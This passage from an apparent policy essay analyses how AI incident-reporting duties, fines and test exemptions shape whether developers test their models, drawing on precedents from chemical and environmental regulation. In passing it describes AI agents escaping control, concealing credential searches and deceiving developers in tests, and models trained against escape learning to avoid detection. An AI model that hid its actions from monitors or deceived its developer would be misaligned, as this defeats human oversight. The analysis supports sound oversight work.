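Let v = 3, k = 1 and D = 10, in units of $100,000. If the chance of a reportable finding is 10%, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is less than v, so the developer runs the test. If lawmakers lower the reporting threshold so that the chance rises to 30%, the right-hand side is 4, and the developer doesn't run it. The lower threshold then leads to no reports from this test instead of three times as many, and the developer doesn't learn about any danger the test would have revealed.

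Developers choose among many tests, some worth more to them than others. The table is based on 100 hypothetical tests whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. It compares a report that costs the developer $1 million with one that costs $200,000, the figure used earlier for a false alarm.

| Chance of a reportable finding | Tests run if a report costs $1 million | Reports | Tests run if a report costs $200,000 | Reports |
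|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 88 | 9 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 84 | 25 |
| 45% | 45 | 20 | 81 | 36 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 78 | 47 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 74 | 59 |

Lowering the threshold produces more reports at first and then fewer if reporting places a heavy burden on developers. When the burden is lighter, the number keeps rising and developers still run most of the tests. A government that wants to lower its threshold should therefore first make reporting less burdensome for developers, for example by keeping reports confidential.

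A developer could also run the test and hide the result. Suppose hiding a finding costs it an average of $500,000 in fines. At a 30% chance of a finding, the expected cost of the test is $100,000 + 0.3 × $500,000 = $250,000, so the developer runs it and hides any finding. If stricter enforcement raises the average fine above $1 million, the developer would rather report a finding than hide it, but then the test isn't worth running. Officials learn nothing in either case, but under the weaker enforcement the developer at least knows about the danger and can fix it.

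*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds the same trade-off in a fuller model, with drug trials as the main example. Stricter enforcement leads companies to hide fewer results, but it also discourages tests, including some whose results they would have reported honestly. One reason is that outsiders trust a silent company more when inspectors have looked for hidden results and found none. An untested product then looks fairly safe, so its maker has less to gain from a test. An AI office could overestimate a model's safety in the same way if it inspected the developer's files, found no alarming results and didn't ask how many tests the developer had run.

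### The economics of disclosure

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies companies that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. Consumers can't see whether a company has tested its product. The company can prove what it found or stay silent, but it can't lie.

If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of silent companies, since some of them haven't tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company can't hide a bad result, so a test is worth less to it and fewer companies test. Consumers then learn everything that companies know, but companies know less. Either rule can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines this.

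Their case for voluntary disclosure is weak when applied to safety reports. In their model, voluntary disclosure helps because consumers hear more good news, whereas an AI authority mainly needs the bad news, which companies would hide. But the model leaves out an important benefit of testing, which is that a developer who finds a danger can often reduce it.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers tests that cost nothing. When buyers know that a test is free, they assume that a silent seller has run it and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. A mandatory disclosure rule can undermine this pressure because buyers can then take silence to mean that the seller never tested. For AI, the closest equivalent is a cheap standard test that every competitor runs.

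Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that requiring sellers to disclose what they know is socially desirable, because voluntary disclosure creates too much incentive to acquire information. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep quiet, or they won't gather socially useful information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that his conclusion about sellers assumes both sides start with the same information. It fails when owners already know more than buyers, just as AI developers know more about their models than governments do.

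Developers also choose what kind of test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. The developer in Example A could record only that its model "did not reach 50%", which would omit the three successes. A reporting law should therefore require developers to keep a record of the number of runs and successes for each test.

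### Why a fine can discourage a search

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains why a government might charge a lower penalty to those who report themselves. Suppose officials inspect 10% of companies and fine each offender they find $10 million, so that an offender pays $1 million on average. If offenders can instead report themselves and pay $1 million, they lose nothing by doing so, and companies have as much reason as before to avoid the offence. Officials then need to inspect only companies that haven't reported. If 30 of 100 companies offend and report themselves, officials inspect 10% of the remaining 70, so inspections fall from 10 to 7.

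This is a good argument for reducing penalties when offenders report promptly, but it applies only if they know what they have done. An AI developer may have to search its agent's transcripts to find out that the agent broke into another company's system.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, drop that assumption. In their model, a company can't fix a problem until it has paid to investigate. The investigation also leaves documents that make it easier for officials to catch the company. In one of their examples, officials detect 30% of violations at companies that have investigated and 15% at companies that haven't.

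Suppose a leak does $6 million in harm. A company can find it for $500,000 and fix it for $4 million, so society gains $1.5 million if the company does both. The government sets the fine at $20 million. A company that finds the leak but doesn't fix it expects to pay 30% of the fine, or $6 million, so it prefers to spend $4 million on the repair. A company that never looks expects to pay only 15%, or $3 million. That is less than the $4.5 million it would spend to find and fix the leak, so it doesn't look.

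The model's solution is a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. If that fine is $40 million, a company that doesn't investigate pays 15% × $40 million, or $6 million, on average, and it becomes cheaper to find and fix the leak. American criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes a company more severely if it knew about the harm.

Officials often can't tell whether a company investigated, but how they caught it may be a clue. Suppose that, among the companies officials catch, 70% of those that investigated are caught through their own documents, compared with 20% of those that didn't. Fining companies $8 million if they were caught through their documents and $48 million otherwise would then produce the same incentives. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest an extra fine for any harm the company would have fixed if it had known. That amounts to liability for what a company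 should have known, and it requires officials to estimate what the repair would have cost.

A company can face fines for violations that its own investigation uncovers. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions of ethanol. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

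In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy to encourage companies to look for their own violations. The agency waived the part of the fine that reflects a violation's seriousness if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that companies used it mostly to disclose minor violations. An AI office that offered similar terms might likewise hear about many trivial faults and few dangerous ones, especially if its offer excluded serious cases.

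Many states went further than the EPA. Some kept audit documents out of court, and some also gave companies immunity from fines. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that protection for documents and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, because they encouraged audits. Sweeping immunity increased pollution, since companies had less reason to prevent it. This is better evidence than a theoretical model, though a factory's emissions are easier to measure than the danger from an AI model.

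### What happened with toxic chemicals

The closest precedent for a duty to report uncertain test results is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law of 1976. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty applies even without proof of harm, and an animal study can be enough to trigger it.

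The act didn't require companies to test most chemicals before selling them. Until Congress amended the act in 2016, the EPA usually had to go through a long rule-making process to order tests, and it first needed evidence about the chemical's risks or about how many people were exposed to it. A company that had never studied a chemical therefore had little to report, and the EPA had little basis for ordering a study.

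In 1991 the EPA invited companies to search their files for studies they should have reported. In return it promised fixed penalties of at most $15,000 a study and $1 million a company, instead of the ordinary maximum of $25,000 for each day of a violation. More than a hundred companies took part and sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The response shows that many companies had run tests despite the duty to report, then failed to report the results, either to hide them or because they judged the risk insubstantial. It also shows that limiting penalties can bring out a lot of information. But the programme could reveal only studies that existed, so the response doesn't show how many tests companies had decided not to run. The number of studies submitted also overstates how much danger companies had concealed. Once a company reached the $1 million cap, it could submit more studies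 without paying more, so it had good reason to include doubtful ones.

DuPont's case also concerned results that a company already had. The company used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that PFOA had passed from a mother to her fetus. It later found the chemical in local drinking water. The EPA learned of this evidence in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing DuPont for local residents, and in 2004 it accused the company of breaking section 8(e). DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties, then the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

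A penalty two decades away gave DuPont little reason to report in 1981. Other companies could conclude from the penalty either that they should report worrying results or that DuPont would have been safer without the blood tests.

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in 1997 that liability law discourages chemical companies from testing the safety of their products. People who sue a chemical company must usually prove that its product caused their illness, which takes scientific studies. The company is best placed to do those studies, but the results may help the people suing it. If it doesn't do them, the case against it may fail for lack of proof. Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that a company that had neglected basic tests would have to show that its product had not caused the harm.

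In 1998 the EPA reported that the public had a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7% of the chemicals sold in the largest volumes, and none for 43%. This scarcity is consistent with Wagner's argument, but tests are expensive and the law rarely required them, so many companies might have skipped them even with no duty to report.

Drug companies must report serious reactions, but they still run expensive trials because they can't sell a new drug without them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. American law has no such general requirement for AI models, so American developers are in a position closer to the chemical companies'.

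### Are AI developers looking less?

Nobody outside the companies can yet say how a duty to report changes what developers look for. California's law has been in force for less than a year. It doesn't require an incident report when a developer finds a new capability, so skipping a capability evaluation doesn't help the developer avoid one.

Developers seem to have looked harder for incidents since the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their records and disclosed more incidents. But publicity and official investigations are more likely to have caused this than any duty to report.

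California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A cautious lawyer at another company could draw the same lesson as from Coors and advise engineers not to keep such a count. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so, but a skipped test leaves little evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely judge, even from published results, whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. Developers can also influence what outside assessors examine, as OpenAI did when it limited investigators to a few weeks of its agents' activity.

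Kolt and colleagues expect a duty to report to have the opposite effect. If developers must report their safety evaluations, outside experts can check their claims, and careless developers come under pressure to invest more in safety. In the model, this raises v, the value of a test to the developer. This happens only if officials notice which developers have little to report and ask why.

A stronger reply is that developers need many of these tests for their own reasons. A test of hacking skill also measures how well a model writes and understands code, which customers pay for. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI ran expensive biology tests before any American law required a report.

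This reply works well for Example A, where the developer would want to know about its model's new skill anyway. It works less well for reviewing old transcripts to find credential searches like the one in Example B, because such a review may turn up embarrassing incidents and won't help sell the model. Investigating past gaps in the logs, as in Example C, has even less commercial value and could reveal a theft that the developer would have to report. A duty to report is therefore more likely to discourage developers from searching old records than from running headline capability evaluations.

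A developer can also run a test badly, for example by stopping after ten runs, using a weak setup or asking staff to give the results orally.

Developers could also respond to a broad duty by changing their models. If every escape from a test environment requires a report, a developer can reduce the number of reports by training the model not to attempt escape. But training can penalize only the attempts that somebody detects, so the model may instead learn to avoid detection. The authority would see fewer reports either way, so it should ask how a developer reduced its reported incidents before treating the drop as good news.

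### Test exemptions

Developers run adversarial tests to produce bad behaviour, so the chance of a reportable finding is high. Without an exemption, a duty to report would discourage these tests most. In the first example, a test with a 30% chance of a finding wasn't worth running. If the law exempts the finding, the test costs only 1, and the developer runs it. An exemption also spares officials thousands of reports about behaviour that testers deliberately provoked.

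However, the exemption can cover real dangers. A model that deceives its developer in a realistic test may do the same in ordinary work, and nobody outside the company would hear about it.

An exemption makes the most sense when the developer can deal with the danger alone. For example, if testers find that a model lies about its mistakes, the developer can retrain it before release. But a model that can break into power companies' systems is a reason to warn those companies, because a rival's model may soon have the same skill. California's exemption fits this distinction fairly well, since it covers only deception of the developer.

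The June draft of the AI Incident Reporting Act has a narrower exemption, which does not cover behaviour likely to recur in deployment. This prevents developers from hiding the most important results, but it also gives them a reason to make their tests less realistic. They learn less from artificial tests, but the results stay exempt from reporting.

As a compromise, each developer could send the authority a regular summary instead of individual reports, stating how many adversarial tests it ran, what they were designed to elicit and how often they succeeded. If this reduced the average cost of a finding from $1 million to $100,000, the test with a 30% chance of a finding would cost $130,000, below its value of $300,000. Developers would still have to report separately any behaviour the test plan didn't mention.

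### Making developers look

The most direct remedy is a separate duty to test. Suppose a developer that skips a required test has a one in five chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected fine is then $200,000. In the example, running the test costs the developer only $100,000 more than it is worth to them, so the fine is enough to make testing worthwhile.

Required tests are hard to specify. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic its smoke is. Companies can meet such requirements and still miss a danger. Fixed requirements would become outdated faster for AI, where models have already reached the top of the scale on some tests. A regulator could instead approve each developer's test plan every year,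 if it had staff who understood the plans.

Lawmakers could also require developers to report when they don't know whether a model has a dangerous capability. The rule suggested earlier for repeatable tests does this by requiring a report unless the developer can rule the capability out. A developer that doesn't test can't rule anything out, so it has to report and pays $1 million. Testing costs it $100,000 + 0.3 × $1 million = $400,000, and also gives it $300,000 in value. The developer therefore has a strong reason to test, and to test thoroughly, since more runs make it easier to rule a danger out. The presumption suggested for missing logs works the same way, and both resemble Wagner's proposal for chemicals.

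This approach requires a list of the dangers to rule out, and nobody can list every odd thing an agent might do. For cases like Example B, a law could instead require developers to search a random sample of transcripts. If an agent conceals a credential search in 0.04% of tasks, the rate used earlier, a developer needs about 7,500 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Software would have to read most of them, and the authority should check that the software recognizes known cases.

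If a developer could have noticed an event without a special test, the law can treat the developer as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have found, as American product-safety rules do. The authority then has to prove what the developer would have found, which is easier when the developer ignored an alert than when nobody had set one up.

### Protection for the company that reports

The June draft also tries to make reports less risky for the developer. Nobody could use a report, or any material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in court. Governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to respond to the danger or enforce the reporting duty itself. Plaintiffs could still sue over the incident if they obtained their evidence independently.

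This protects the report better than the test behind it. Developers run capability evaluations for many reasons, so the results would probably not count as material created solely for a report. Suppose a finding costs the developer $1 million, with $700,000 of that coming from the existence of the test records and $300,000 from the report. Even if the law eliminated the cost of the report, the test would cost $100,000 + 0.3 × $700,000 = $310,000, slightly more than it is worth. Lawmakers could extend the protection to test results, but the evidence from state environmental laws suggests they should keep it limited, because a developer that is immune from the consequences of its negligence has less reason to be careful.

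The draft combines this protection with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that hid a finding for 30 days could owe $60 million. Without a duty to test, though, such fines give developers a reason not to look for problems, because they can be fined only for hiding what they find. Lower penalties for late but voluntary reports would encourage developers to disclose old findings, as they did for chemicals. A permanent discount would be a mistake, because developers could wait to see whether anyone else discovered the problem.

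Kolt and colleagues instead suggest rewarding developers that contribute safety information by giving only them access to what others contribute. This might persuade a developer to report a new jailbreak, since it would want to know about the next one, but it is unlikely to persuade one to report the theft of its best model.

### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees often know which results their company has hidden and which tests it has cancelled. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the act to the government, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Violations include failing to report an incident and, for large developers, failing to follow their own safety frameworks, so the protection extends to an employee who reports that such a company skipped a test it had promised to run. If the law protected only employees who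 reported hidden results, companies would have another reason to avoid testing.

Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents get wider protection. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. An engineer in Example C might therefore be able to warn the attorney general about stolen weights even when the company has no duty to report the theft.

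The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the act. The act doesn't make clear which employees qualify for the wider protection. Employees have to judge whether a danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the act, which is very hard to do from a single test result. The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the act, although an employee can also sue for damages. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, so the contractor in Example C would be taking a risk by telling officials that colleagues routinely share passwords.

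Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and inform the board every quarter. That makes it harder for managers to claim that nobody knew. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a report to the federal government, but it does not protect employees who do so.

Outside evaluators could report directly to the authority so that a developer couldn't hide the findings. But if evaluations are voluntary, a developer that fears the result can avoid hiring an evaluator or choose one known for mild conclusions. Direct reports therefore need to come with compulsory evaluations. The July version of FRONTIER would require both for the largest developers, roughly five companies. Each would have to retain a licensed outside organization, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic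 risk to the Commerce Department.

Even when audits are compulsory, auditors depend on the developer for money and access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between developers and auditors, and that work be done on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Their paper also describes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, which nobody can yet achieve. Until someone can, auditors should report what the developer refused to show them as well as what they found.
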